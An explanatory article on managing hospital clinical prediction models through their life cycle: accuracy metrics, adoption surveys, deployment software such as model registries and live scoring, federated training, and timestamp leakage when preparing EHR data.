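# Life-cycle management of predictive AI models in healthcare, from data ingestion to production

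## What a hospital prediction model is and what its life cycle includes

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of an event, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or readmission soon after discharge. Hospitals use these models to decide which patients to check first, and insurers use them to find members who may soon need expensive care. Life-cycle management is the work of keeping such a model accurate and useful from the time someone proposes it until the hospital switches it off. Much of this work comes after the stages that a research paper on the model would cover.

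*Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, a paper on models for deteriorating inpatients, defines a clinical prediction model as any model that uses several inputs to estimate an individual patient's risk of a disease, condition or future event. The definition doesn't require modern machine learning. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models in clinical use. Fifteen were logistic regressions, a statistical method that is decades old. Another 16 were random forests, which average over many decision trees, and 12 were gradient boosting machines, which add up small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

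### An hourly deterioration score

Take a model that estimates, every hour, whether a patient on an ordinary ward will need intensive care or die within the next 24 hours. On the hour (the prediction time), a program reads the patient's latest heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood results from the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which the hospital documents and manages care. Each of these inputs is a feature. In a logistic regression, the program multiplies each feature x by a weight b, adds up the products, and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1:

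p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

If p is 0.07, the patient's estimated risk is 7%. The weights come from training, in which developers give a fitting algorithm the records of thousands of past patients. Each record is paired with a label, which is the recorded outcome (here, whether the patient went to intensive care or died). The algorithm then searches for the weights that best fit those outcomes.

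The hospital also sets a threshold, say 10%, and the system pages a nurse whenever a score is at or above it. The system recalculates the score every hour with fresh data, so a four-day stay produces 96 scores. A score is not a diagnosis, and it changes nothing for the patient until someone goes to the bedside.

A large language model that summarizes a patient's chart is an example of generative AI. It produces text, and two doctors may disagree about whether the summary is good. The deterioration score, in contrast, is a number that predicts a defined event, so the hospital can wait 24 hours and count how often the model was right. The two categories overlap somewhat, because researchers have also tried using language models to make predictions. Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, found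 30 studies of generative AI in intensive care, and five of the models were meant to predict death.

Image analysis differs from risk prediction mainly in its input and purpose. Software that reads a mammogram, for example, looks for something already present in the image. *The Healthcare AI Lifecycle*, an introductory web series that draws on a doctoral thesis, contrasts such tools, which the US Food and Drug Administration certifies, with the risk-estimate systems that hospitals and software vendors build and run without certification.

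### The stages

*The Healthcare AI Lifecycle* divides the work into development and implementation, with five stages in each. The list below includes those ten stages and adds promotion, impact assessment (which Saelmans and colleagues include in their pipeline) and retirement.

1. Task selection: clinicians and managers name the event to predict and the action that a high score should set off.
2. Data access: engineers obtain past records from the EHR and other hospital systems.
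3. Data preparation: the team defines the cohort (the patients or admissions to include), the label and the features, and keeps out anything that nobody would know at prediction time, an error called label leakage.
4. Training: an algorithm fits the model to the prepared records.
5. Validation: developers measure accuracy on patients whose records played no part in training, ideally including patients from other hospitals.
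6. Technical integration: engineers connect the model to live data and to the screens where clinicians will see its output.
7. Prospective validation: the model runs on live patients, often in a silent trial, during which clinicians cannot see the scores.
8. Promotion: the people responsible approve one particular version and move it into live use.
9. Workflow integration: ward staff agree who responds to an alert, how fast, and with what.
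10. Impact assessment: evaluators compare care or outcomes with and without the model.
11. Monitoring: staff watch the model's inputs, outputs and accuracy for drift, meaning any change after release.
12. Updating: developers adjust the model, retrain it or replace it, which sends the new version back through the earlier checks.
13. Retirement: the hospital switches the model off and tells the people who relied on it.

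Who carries out these stages depends on who built the model. When the EHR vendor supplies it, the vendor's staff have usually finished the first five stages on other hospitals' data, and the local team starts at technical integration. An outside company's model arrives in much the same state but needs its own connection to the EHR. A hospital that builds its own model has to carry out every stage, but it can change the label or the features when it wants to, which a vendor's customers often cannot do.

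### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose a hospital runs the deterioration model on 10,000 admissions, and 200 of the patients (2%) deteriorate. For simplicity, an admission counts as an alert if any of its hourly scores reaches the threshold. The model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
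| No alert | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event for whom the system alerts, here 160 of 200. The other 40 are missed cases. Specificity is the share of patients without the event for whom the system does not alert, here 8,820 of 9,800.

A nurse who receives an alert wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this patient is in trouble. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. Here it is 160 of 1,140, or 14%. For every true alert there are about six false ones, from a model whose headline figures were 80% and 90%. The cause is the event rate. Patients who stay well outnumber the others 49 to 1, so even a 10% error rate among them swamps the true alerts. In general:

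PPV = (sensitivity × event rate) / (sensitivity × event rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − event rate))

On a ward with sicker patients and an event rate of 10%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 800 true alerts and 900 false ones, a PPV of 47%. A PPV measured in one place is therefore a poor guide to the PPV in another unless the event rates are close.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If a higher threshold lowered sensitivity to 60% and raised specificity to 96%, the hospital would see 120 true alerts and 392 false ones. PPV would rise to 23%, but the number of missed cases would double to 80. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with an unnecessary visit, and on how many visits the nurses can make.

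AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the model without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every patient who deteriorated scored higher than every patient who did not. If the model in the example gave only two scores, "alert" and "no alert", its AUROC with ties counted as half would be the average of sensitivity and specificity, 0.85, which many papers would report as a good result. It would also be 0.85 on the sicker ward, because AUROC does not depend on the event rate. For the same reason, it does not show how many false alerts the staff will have to answer.

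AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. If the average predicted risk over the 10,000 admissions were 4%, the model would predict 400 events where 200 happened. Halving every score would correct the total but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Without that correction, a fixed 10% threshold would set off too many alerts, and a doctor who told a family the risk was 30% might be giving them twice the true figure.

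Developers check calibration much less often than ranking. In *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 109 papers published between 1995 and 2020, each presenting a new regression-based model. In 87 of them, the developers reported some measure of how well the model separated patients with the outcome from those without, but only 31 (28%) contained any information on calibration. The share was only slightly higher among models that reach patients. Saelmans and colleagues found that developers had checked calibration for 32% of the 56 such models they studied.

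### Use in US hospitals

Most US hospitals now have at least one such model. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the federal office for health technology policy, reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their EHR in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Use was lower among small, rural and independent hospitals. Generative AI was less common. TechTarget's *Survey: A third of U.S. hospitals are early adopters of genAI* reported that 31.5% of hospitals were early adopters, based on the same 2024 survey.

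The 71% figure comes from the American Hospital Association's annual information technology survey, which 51% of non-federal acute care hospitals answered in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to account for differences between hospitals that replied and those that did not, and excluded "don't know" answers. Hospitals could count any predictive model that displays its output in the EHR, including older statistical scores such as APACHE IV, which estimates the risk of death in intensive care. The 71% therefore includes hospitals with only one such score, even if no one on the wards looks at it.

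Hospitals that used any predictive AI gave these uses:

| Use | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting risks for inpatients (e.g. sepsis, falls) | 92% | 92% |
| Finding high-risk outpatients for follow-up | 78% | 87% |
| Scheduling (e.g. predicting missed appointments) | 51% | 67% |
| Billing | 36% | 61% |
| Recommending treatments | 43% | 45% |
| Monitoring health (e.g. through wearables) | 34% | 33% |

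Inpatient risk prediction, which includes the deterioration score, had almost no room left to grow. Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025) also gives 92% for 2024. The growth was in administration. Some of the jump in billing may reflect decisions by a few large hospital systems, since Chang and colleagues attribute part of the change in models from outside companies and in-house teams to whole systems adopting a tool at once.

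In 2024, 80% of hospitals using predictive AI had models from their EHR vendor, 52% had models from an outside company and 50% had models developed in-house. Many hospitals used more than one source. The share with models from their EHR vendor was almost unchanged from 79% the year before, while the share with models from outside companies fell from 59% and the share with in-house models fell from 54%. Use of predictive AI also differed by EHR vendor. Among hospitals using the market-leading vendor, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals on other systems, although differences in size and finances between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

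These answers date from April to September 2024. The American Hospital Association's *Information Technology Supplement File Layout* (2026) describes the data file for the 2025 wave, and the 2026 questionnaire (American Hospital Association, 2026) again includes questions on AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reports a newer poll of executives at 120 health systems by the market research firm Eliciting Insights. In that poll, 75% of the systems used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. This figure covers all kinds of AI and counts health systems instead of hospitals, so it does not show whether the 71% has risen.

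### How many published models reach use

*All models are wrong and yours are useless* (Markowetz, 2024) states a view common in the field, that clinicians never use most published prediction models. From a random sample, Arshi and colleagues estimated that researchers had published about 248,000 papers developing clinical prediction models by 2024, though this figure involves extrapolating beyond the years they searched.

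The best direct count comes from *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models* (Arshi, Cowley and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up of the same 109 papers. The team searched for later publications on each model and asked the developers whether anyone had used it in practice. Developers of 34 models replied, and they reported clinical use for 17. That is half of the models with a reply but only 16% of all 109, and the team warns that developers with a model in use may have been more willing to answer. So Markowetz's claim is probably right, but this survey does not prove it.

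Its findings on evidence are firmer because they do not depend on who replied. After the original paper, researchers tested 18 of the 109 models in a new population or time period, and assessed the effect on care for only one. Of the 17 models in clinical use, four had a later external validation and none had a published impact assessment. Half of the 17 were in use at five sites or fewer, but the top quarter were in use at 347 or more. A few widely distributed models can thus supply many hospitals, so adoption among hospitals can be high even when few published models are put into use.

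The sample contains only regression models and stops at 2020. The nearest equivalent for machine learning is the intensive care review by Berkhout and colleagues, who graded 1,263 studies published between July 2020 and June 2024 by how close the work had come to routine care. Of these, 936 (74%) went no further than a prototype, 302 reached external validation, and 25 (2%) put a model into a clinical environment. Five of those 25 hid the results from staff, five tested feasibility and 15 measured effectiveness. No study described a model in routine use. However, these figures count studies rather than models, and 13 of the 25 concerned images or video instead of risk scores. Hospitals also have little reason to publish a paper when they start using a vendor's deterioration score, so a journal search will miss many of the models in use on wards.

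## The software that carries a model from development to use

A finished model can be a very small file. The hourly deterioration score is a formula and a list of weights that a data scientist can run on a laptop. To score every patient on a ward every hour, a hospital also needs software that fetches the data, computes the features, runs the right version of the model, shows the result and keeps a record. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (2024) gives the difficulty of this engineering as one reason so few published models reach patients, and one that researchers seldom discuss.

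Suryanarayanan, Iyer and colleagues (2020), in *A Canonical Architecture For Predictive Analytics on Longitudinal Patient Records*, proposed a design for all of this software. The team worked at IBM, and its design has four parts:

- The development toolkit is where data scientists import records, define the cohort and train models.
- The feature repository stores features, together with the programs that compute them.
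- The model management subsystem contains the model registry, a database of model versions with their code, data, metrics and approval status. It also runs the models.
- The inference framework receives requests for predictions and answers them.

### From a request to a score

Suppose the ward's patient list needs a fresh score for one patient. In the IBM design, this happens:

1. The patient list sends a request to a gateway, the network address at which the system accepts all requests.
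2. The inference framework asks the model registry for the model that handles this task.
3. The registry returns a model specification. This contains the address of the running model, the feature generators that the developers used in training, the programs that can explain the prediction, and the model's provenance (its algorithm, training inputs, parameters and metrics).
4. The framework obtains the patient's features using the listed feature generators, which are small programs that turn raw records into features. If the feature repository already holds a value, the framework can simply look it up.
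5. The framework sends the features to the serving process, a separate program with the model loaded, and gets back a probability, say 0.12.
6. The explanation programs add further information, such as which features raised the score most.
7. The framework sends the answer to the patient list and writes the request and the response to a log.

If a nurse reports that the alert was wrong, the system stores the report too, and monitoring programs use it to check the model's accuracy.

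Because the patient list does not need to specify a model version, the hospital can replace the model by updating an entry in the registry, without changing the software on the ward. But a wrong entry would reach every ward at once, so the hospital has to control who may edit the registry.

The list of feature generators prevents a fault that is hard to notice. Suppose a data scientist writes training code for "latest heart rate" that ignores readings more than 12 hours old, and a hospital programmer later rewrites the feature for live use but leaves out this rule. If a patient's monitor came off yesterday, the live model receives yesterday's heart rate, where the training code would have recorded a missing value. Nothing crashes, and the score looks normal. In the IBM design, training and live use both call a single program for the feature. Another team that needs heart rate can find that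 program in the repository instead of writing its own.

The repository also makes predictions faster. A feature such as "number of admissions in the past five years" requires a search through a long history, so the system computes it in advance. Stored values can go out of date, so Suryanarayanan and colleagues record which features depend on which data. New data can then trigger an update of only the affected features.

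### From a training run to a registered model

A training run begins in the development toolkit, which imports records from EHRs, insurance claims and other sources and converts them to a common format. Data scientists choose a cohort and an outcome, then search the feature repository for useful features. If they need a new one, they write a feature generator and add it to the catalog with a description.

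The training program then creates an entry in the model registry before fitting a model. The entry specifies the training and test data, the algorithm and its settings, the feature generators, the metrics and the thresholds, and the program updates it during the run. Because the entry exists before fitting starts, a run that fails or gives a poor result still leaves a record of its settings.

Next, the feature generators run in parallel, except where one needs another's output. The shock index, for example, is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure, so its generator must run after those that produce these two features. The training program fits several models, adjusts their calibration, checks for bias and estimates how much each feature contributes. The registry collects the metrics from every experiment, and the team uses them to choose an algorithm and settings. The chosen model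 is then in the registry, with its specification and history, ready for the release process that determines whether it is promoted.

### What versioning must cover

If a deployed model starts behaving oddly, someone has to find out how the developers made it. The model file alone is not enough for this. For the deterioration score, the record would need at least the following:

| Item | Example | Problem if it is missing |
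|---|---|---|
| Data | The exact extract of past admissions | A later extract includes corrected results, so a rerun gives a different model |
| Feature code | The 12-hour rule for heart rate | Live and training values differ under the same name |
| Parameters | The algorithm's settings and random seed | Nobody can repeat the training run |
| Model file | The fitted weights | The hospital cannot restore the version that produced a disputed score |
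| Software environment | The versions of the programming libraries | The same code gives different results on another machine |

Programmers track versions of their code with a tool called git. Patient data sets are usually too large for git, so the IBM team added DVC, a tool that stores the data elsewhere and keeps a small pointer to each data file alongside the code. A single git identifier then specifies the version of both the code and the data. The team built its registry for parameters, metrics and model files on MLflow, an open-source program that records training runs.

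*An MLOps Solution Framework for Transitioning Machine Learning Models into eHealth Systems* (Basile, Calefato and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same three tools for an Italian research program on preventive health. With them, an engineer can trace a deployed model to its registry entry, then to the training run that produced it, and then to the data and code used in that run. Every link depends on staff using the tools consistently. If a data scientist copies a model file straight to the server, the registry has no record of where it came from. Basile and colleagues also warn that many training methods involve chance, so a run is hard to repeat exactly even with good records. All three tools can run on a hospital's own computers, which matters where patient data must stay on site.

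Many hospitals have much weaker records than this. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, analyzed the American Hospital Association's technology surveys and found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A jump this large in one year may partly reflect how people answered the question. But the survey asked only for the type of developer (the EHR vendor, another company or the hospital itself), and a hospital that can't answer that is unlikely to know which data went into the model.

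Keeping every version of the data can also conflict with privacy law. The University of Leipzig Medical Center runs an alert system that saves all incoming patient data in a log that programs can add to but not change. European law gives patients a right to have their data deleted. To honor a deletion request, the hospital currently has to wipe the entire log and reload everything except that patient's records, as Twrdik, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AMPEL Platform*.

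### What the IBM team tested

Suryanarayanan and colleagues used part of their system on a database of about 330,000 insurance claims from about 220,000 people. A team of more than 20 people in several time zones built models for two outcomes chosen with hospital administrators and clinicians. They tried more than 10 types of model on over 530 raw features and ran more than 1,000 experiments in a month. The team reported that it could trace every experiment from the input data to the final model.

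This is reasonable evidence that the toolkit and the registry can keep a large, scattered team organized. Without such a system, 1,000 experiments in a month would probably leave files that nobody could match to their data. But the evaluation was qualitative. The team called its early experience "quite positive" and planned formal user studies. It did not measure the time saved or the errors prevented, and it had no comparison group working without the system.

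The team had built the development toolkit and the model management subsystem but was still working on the inference service and the feature repository, the parts that matter to a nurse. The request described above was therefore still only planned. The data would not have been a demanding test of it either. People had 1.5 claims on average, so there was little need to search long histories, and insurance claims usually arrive days or weeks after the care they describe.

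### Two later prototypes

Turning research code into the kind of training program that IBM described can take a lot of work, as the SPIRA project at the University of São Paulo shows. SPIRA's model analyzes speech for signs of respiratory insufficiency, so its input is sound instead of EHR data. *Making a Pipeline Production-Ready* (Lawand, Lam and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the model's training code.

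The researchers wrote the first version to show that the model worked. One section mixed together the code for setting random seeds, checking settings and loading data, so changing one part risked breaking the others. For the second version, a student read this code line by line to work out what it was meant to do, then rewrote it as separate modules. For the third version, two more students split the code into programs that run one after another, so the team can restart from a failed stage instead of repeating the whole run. The students also added automated tests, which would have been difficult earlier because nobody had written down what the first version should do.

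SPIRA has not reached live care, and its feature store and model registry were still proposals in 2025. Its plan for serving the model accounts for hospitals that have poor internet connections, which the IBM design does not. The app stores recordings on the device until it can send them. They then wait in a queue for a server with a graphics processor, so a sudden burst does not overload the model.

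In *SepsisAI Orchestrator*, Ospitia, Sanabria and García-Henao (2026) built serving software around an existing sepsis model. Each part runs in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs, so that it works the same way on any machine. When a clinician selects a patient on a dashboard, the prediction service fetches the patient's record from a database, computes the risk and returns it. A separate program, Kubernetes, starts extra copies of the service when needed and restarts any that fail.

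The team tested this on one workstation with simulated users and public intensive care data. It wanted 95% of requests to finish within half a second. With 100 users and three copies of the service, 95% finished within 0.26 seconds. With 1,000 users, that time rose to 3.3 seconds and 17.4% of requests failed. Running 12 copies eliminated the failures and cut the time to 1.41 seconds, but 24 and 48 copies were slower than 12 because they had to share a processor that could run only 12 threads at once.

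These tests are useful for choosing hardware, but no clinician used the system with patients, and the records came from files instead of a working EHR. It is also unclear how many hospitals would ever have 1,000 clinicians requesting a sepsis score at the same time.

### DEPLOYR on live records

Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) built DEPLOYR to let Stanford researchers run their own models on current patient data from a working EHR. They tested it on 12 models that each predict whether a blood test result will be abnormal. When a clinician signs an order for the test, the EHR sends the patient's identifier to a program in the hospital's cloud account. The program requests the patient's data from the EHR's live database, computes the features and runs the model.

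The program then saves the prediction with the time, the patient's identifier and the feature values. Saving the feature values makes later checks easier than keeping only a log of requests and responses, because nobody has to reconstruct the model's input. Once the laboratory has finished, another program adds the true result, which gives the team a running measure of accuracy.

From January 11 to February 15, 2023, the 12 models ran as a silent trial. Every model had a lower AUROC than on stored data. The drop ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium (from 0.79 to 0.71) and averaged about 0.05. Corbin and colleagues suggest several causes. Patients or practice may have changed since the training data ended in 2021. Some data in the research database may not have been available at the moment of the order. The models were also trained on a research copy of the EHR, several processing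 steps away from the live database. The researchers had to match each item between the two, and imperfect matches are a form of infrastructure shift. The trial could not separate these causes, but it does show a limit of the IBM design, because a shared feature generator only helps if the data going into it mean the same thing in development and production.

A second Stanford team used DEPLOYR to run a model that predicts the results of a genetic test for blood cancers. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.77 on live orders and 0.76 on stored data, even though an EHR update changed the names of medications during the study. The similar scores are encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval for the live figure ran from 0.66 to 0.87, so the model could have lost as much accuracy as the sodium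 model did without the study detecting it.

Neither study used predictions to guide care, but several of DEPLOYR's developers later joined a project that did. *SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized pilot covering 9,270 admissions in two hospitals, using a model that predicts when a repeat blood count is likely to be stable. Patients averaged 1.54 blood counts in the 52 hours after an alert, compared with 1.82 without it, a 15% reduction.

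### Batch and real-time scoring

The deterioration score runs every hour on all patients in the ward, an approach called batch scoring. DEPLOYR can also do this, using a timer that starts the program every 15 minutes, for example. Because the program isn't started by a clinician's click, it must first get the list of patients on the ward from the EHR. The 12 blood test models instead ran in real time, with each prediction starting as soon as someone signed an order.

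Batch scoring is simpler, but it adds a delay. If a worrying blood result arrives at 14:01, an hourly score will not include it until 15:00. The delay is much longer at hospitals that score from a copy of the EHR refreshed once a day. A daily refresh may be good enough for listing patients to call after discharge, but it would be of little use for predicting admission to intensive care within 24 hours.

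Whether a model runs on a timer or when a doctor orders a test also affects which patients it scores. In the second case, it scores only patients whose doctor ordered the test, and Corbin and colleagues advise developers to select the training cohort by the same rule. Developers can also combine the two methods by calculating scores on a timer, storing them in the EHR, and checking the stored score when a doctor places an order.

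The Leipzig system, built on its developers' open-source platform, AMPEL, starts a calculation whenever relevant data change. Each new creatinine result (a blood measure of kidney function) triggers a check for kidney injury, using data from the previous seven days. This avoids delay and the wasted work of rescoring patients whose data have not changed, but it requires more careful message handling. If two creatinine results arrived in the wrong order, a rising value would look like a falling one. AMPEL therefore keeps messages in order within each hospital stay. It may deliver a message twice after a fault, so the receiving programs discard duplicates.

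In six months of live care, this system alerted staff to 3,755 possible kidney injuries of varying severity. The alerts went to the shared email inbox of a team that reviews medication. Twrdik and colleagues plan to report separately on how many of the alerts mattered clinically. So far the platform has run only the kidney-injury algorithm, which recognizes an injury from its effect on creatinine instead of predicting one. The evidence therefore concerns the software infrastructure, and a predictive model on the same platform would still need its own tests.

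### Inside the EHR or beside it

A hospital can run a model on its EHR vendor's own platform. The vendor then maintains the connection to the data, and hospitals with the same EHR can share models more easily. The platform suits the vendor's models better than a hospital's own. Corbin and colleagues built DEPLOYR partly because it was still difficult to put a model trained on Stanford's research database onto such a platform.

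An EHR can also limit what a model can calculate or display. Undated slides from Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, list problems that its staff found when they checked live risk scores against the originals. The EHR had trouble with ratios such as the shock index, timestamps differed between the stored and live data, and staff made errors when they copied the scoring rules by hand. The EHR also dropped the decimal places from the final score, which affected the alert threshold. For example, if the threshold is 10% and the software rounds to whole numbers, a patient whose risk is 9.6% sets off an alert that the developers never intended.

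Software that runs beside the EHR can use any type of model, but it depends on access that the hospital or the vendor may limit. In Leipzig, hospital policy barred the record system from sending data directly to other software and barred uncertified programs from requesting it. The AMPEL developers had to use a commercial tool to copy the records continuously into a second database, then monitor that database for changes. They expect every hospital that adopts AMPEL to write its own connection.

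Software that runs outside the EHR can still show its results within it. DEPLOYR calculates its scores outside the EHR but can write them back into patient lists, charts or alerts. The sepsis platform has its own dashboard, which is easier to build, but nurses have to open it separately.

Computing power is a small part of the cost, at least for models of this size. Stanford's five-week silent trial used less than $300 of cloud services, and the Leipzig system needs about as much computing power as a desktop PC. Staff cost far more. Corbin and colleagues list engineers for the data connections, data scientists for the models, EHR specialists to repair the links after upgrades, and network and security staff. A small hospital may have none of these people, which helps explain why so many small hospitals use their vendor's models.

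### Training across hospitals without pooling data

In all the designs above, developers train the model on data in one place. Federated learning lets several hospitals train a model together while each keeps its own records. A central server sends every hospital the same starting model. Each hospital trains it briefly on local patients and returns the new weights, and the server averages them and sends out the result for another round. In the usual method, larger hospitals count for more:

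w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here w₁ is the first hospital's value for a weight and n₁ is its number of training records. Suppose a city hospital with 9,000 admissions learns a value of 0.50 for a weight and a rural hospital with 1,000 learns 0.90. The average is 0.54, much closer to the city hospital's value. The shared model could therefore improve overall while getting worse for the rural patients.

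*Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Gorkhali and Shrestha, 2026) proposes a design in which each new model version is tested at every hospital. A central server would hold the approved code, the registry and the audit records, and each hospital would run a container with the training program. For every round, the registry would record the model version, the hospitals that took part, the container version, the training and privacy settings, the averaging method, each hospital's test results and the approval status.

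Provenance is harder to track here than in a single hospital because no one can inspect all the data. Each hospital converts its own records into features, so one site could change its heart rate code and distort the shared model without anyone at the center seeing the cause. Gorkhali and Shrestha therefore want the registry to also track the version of each hospital's data conversion. Privacy isn't guaranteed either, since an attacker can sometimes reconstruct patient data from the weights a hospital returns. Encryption can hide each hospital's contribution from the server, but it complicates the process if a hospital drops out partway through a round. Adding random noise to the weights protects individual patients better but sacrifices some accuracy.

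The design comes from a literature review, and nobody has yet run it in live care. A simpler kind of federated system has worked across hospitals. *Cumulus* (2024) describes a public health project at five US sites, three with Epic EHRs, one with a Cerner EHR and one with its own connection to a local database. The team sent two of the sites a program that defined a medical condition and could run on each site's own records. It also tested a dashboard that gave public health agencies combined figures from two organizations.

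## Bringing patient data in

The deterioration model needs current values for features such as breathing rate and creatinine. Developers train it on values from a research database, which received them later and in a different form. If the research values differ from the current ones, the model can perform worse on the ward than it did in development.

### From the bedside to the research warehouse

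Suppose a nurse draws a patient's blood at 06:00 on Monday. The sample goes to the laboratory, which has its own software. An analyzer measures the creatinine, a technologist checks the result, and a program sends the result to the EHR at 07:40. At 08:20 the nurse counts the patient's breathing rate but has no time to type it in. At 10:13 the nurse enters the rate and gives 08:20 as the time of the observation.

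Overnight, a program copies both values from the EHR's live database to a reporting database, where large queries cannot slow down the software that the wards use. A second program reorganizes the data and loads them into a research warehouse. Engineers call each of these transfers ETL (extract, transform, load).

| Step | Creatinine | Breathing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse draws blood or counts breaths | Monday 06:00 | Monday 08:20 |
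| Value enters the EHR | Monday 07:40 | Monday 10:13 |
| Value reaches the reporting database | Tuesday 02:00 | Tuesday 02:00 |
| Value reaches the research warehouse | Thursday | Thursday |

The times are invented but show realistic delays. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes this route at University of Michigan Health, where data typically reached the warehouse one day to one week after someone entered them in the EHR.

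That delay is too long for a live model, so the Michigan team added a second way to get data. Custom programs requested current medications, vital signs and ward locations from the EHR, with a delay of less than eight hours. Eight hours is about one nursing shift, the longest that staff normally take to record non-urgent information. The team still used the warehouse for older history, such as drugs from previous admissions.

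Suppose the deterioration score runs at 09:00 on Monday. It can use the creatinine result but not the breathing rate, which nobody has entered yet. In the warehouse, however, the breathing rate is timestamped 08:20. A developer who reconstructs the 09:00 score from all data timestamped before 09:00 will include the breathing rate, and the model will train on a value that was unavailable when the score ran.

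### Three times for every value

To avoid this error, developers need to distinguish three times:

- The event time is when the thing happened, such as the nurse counting the breaths at 08:20.
- The entry time is when someone recorded it, here 10:13.
- The availability time is when the model could first read it. For a model that reads the EHR directly, this is also about 10:13. For one that reads a copy refreshed at noon, it is 12:00.

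Laboratory results have even more timestamps. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists the times of the order, the planned collection, the actual collection, the preliminary result and the final result. A positive result for bacteria in the blood often arrives more than a day after the nurse takes the sample. The paper recommends using the result time for features and the collection time for labels. If blood drawn at 06:00 shows a kidney injury, the patient had the injury at 06:00, but the result was not available to the model until the laboratory reported it.

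For features, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EHR2Trace*, a system for converting hospital records, put the rule as a formula. A model that predicts at time τ may use an event e only if:

t_event(e) ≤ τ and t_available(e) ≤ τ

They applied their system to a sample of 100 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. For 71% of events with a timestamp, the availability time was later than the event time. Many of these delays hardly matter, such as an antibiotic dose that appeared in the record within about a minute, but others limit what data a prediction can use. One patient had blood drawn for a thyroid test 40 hours after admission, and the result appeared at 48 hours, so a prediction at 44 hours could not use it. For another patient, a test on fluid from the lungs has an availability time about 61 days after the sample was taken.

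Many databases do not record when an entry became available. At the University of Colorado, Yang and colleagues had to assume that almost every event became available the moment it happened. Albu and colleagues recommend a more cautious option, which is to date an entry at the end of the period it belongs to. For example, the developer would treat a breathing rate from the morning shift as available only when that shift ends. The model may lose some values it could have used, but it will not train on values that were not yet available at the time of prediction.

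### How backdated entries mislead developers

Staff backdate entries for ordinary reasons. A nurse may see a patient at 09:12 and complete the chart at 11:31, and the software may fill in 08:00, the planned time of the task. Albu and colleagues suggest looking for columns with many exact-hour timestamps, which can be a sign of backdating. *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records* reports interviews in which nurses said they sometimes gave a drug before the doctor had updated the order, then recorded a time that complied with the rules.

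Late entry also makes the recorded event time less accurate. In *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering*, Bradley, Barbosa and colleagues (2026) had observers note when 1,217 events, such as the first incision, happened in a children's hospital's operating rooms. Nurses recorded about half of the events late, and 17% of the times in the EHR were wrong by more than a minute. The error rate was 1.3% when nurses recorded the event immediately and 38% when they waited more than 20 minutes. Operating room nurses are unusually busy at some of these moments, so rates on an ordinary ward may differ.

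Until a late entry arrives, a live model has to work without it. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* describes a program that compares drug orders with the doses nurses give. The program cannot catch a wrong dose until the nurse records it. Waiting longer for late entries leaves patients unprotected for longer, but waiting too briefly causes false alarms about doses that nurses have given but not yet recorded.

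Filtering patient records by chart time can make a model's test misleading. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) gives an example from a benchmark that asks a model to predict a patient's diagnosis at 17:47. The discharge summary, which names the diagnosis as a flare of Crohn's disease, has a chart time of midnight that morning, but the hospital's system did not store it until 18:19. A program that filters on chart time therefore gives the model a document containing the diagnosis it is supposed to predict.

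Yang and colleagues measured how large the effect can be. They trained models on 104,858 MIMIC-IV patients to predict six hours after admission which patients would die by the day after discharge, and tested the models on another 13,052 patients. For one model, they moved every diagnosis from the stay back to the time of admission, an easy error to make because diagnosis codes often lack their own timestamps.

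| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Backdated diagnoses | Backdated diagnoses | 0.965 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Only what was available at six hours | 0.642 |
| Only what was available at six hours | Only what was available at six hours | 0.829 |

The backdated test made a poor model look excellent. Backdating also made the model worse, because it learned to rely on entries that do not exist six hours into a real stay.

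Smaller timing errors affected performance much less. When Yang and colleagues filtered the training data on event time alone and left the diagnoses as they were, the AUROC on correctly filtered data changed by no more than 0.012. *EarlyDx* (2026), which tested how well language models name diagnoses at admission, also found a modest effect. Switching from event time to storage time removed 19.3% of radiology reports and 2.7% of laboratory results, and the best model's F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity, fell from 0.546 to 0.512. Developers should therefore look for information from the end of a stay before they look for smaller errors, such as a laboratory result that appears an hour early.

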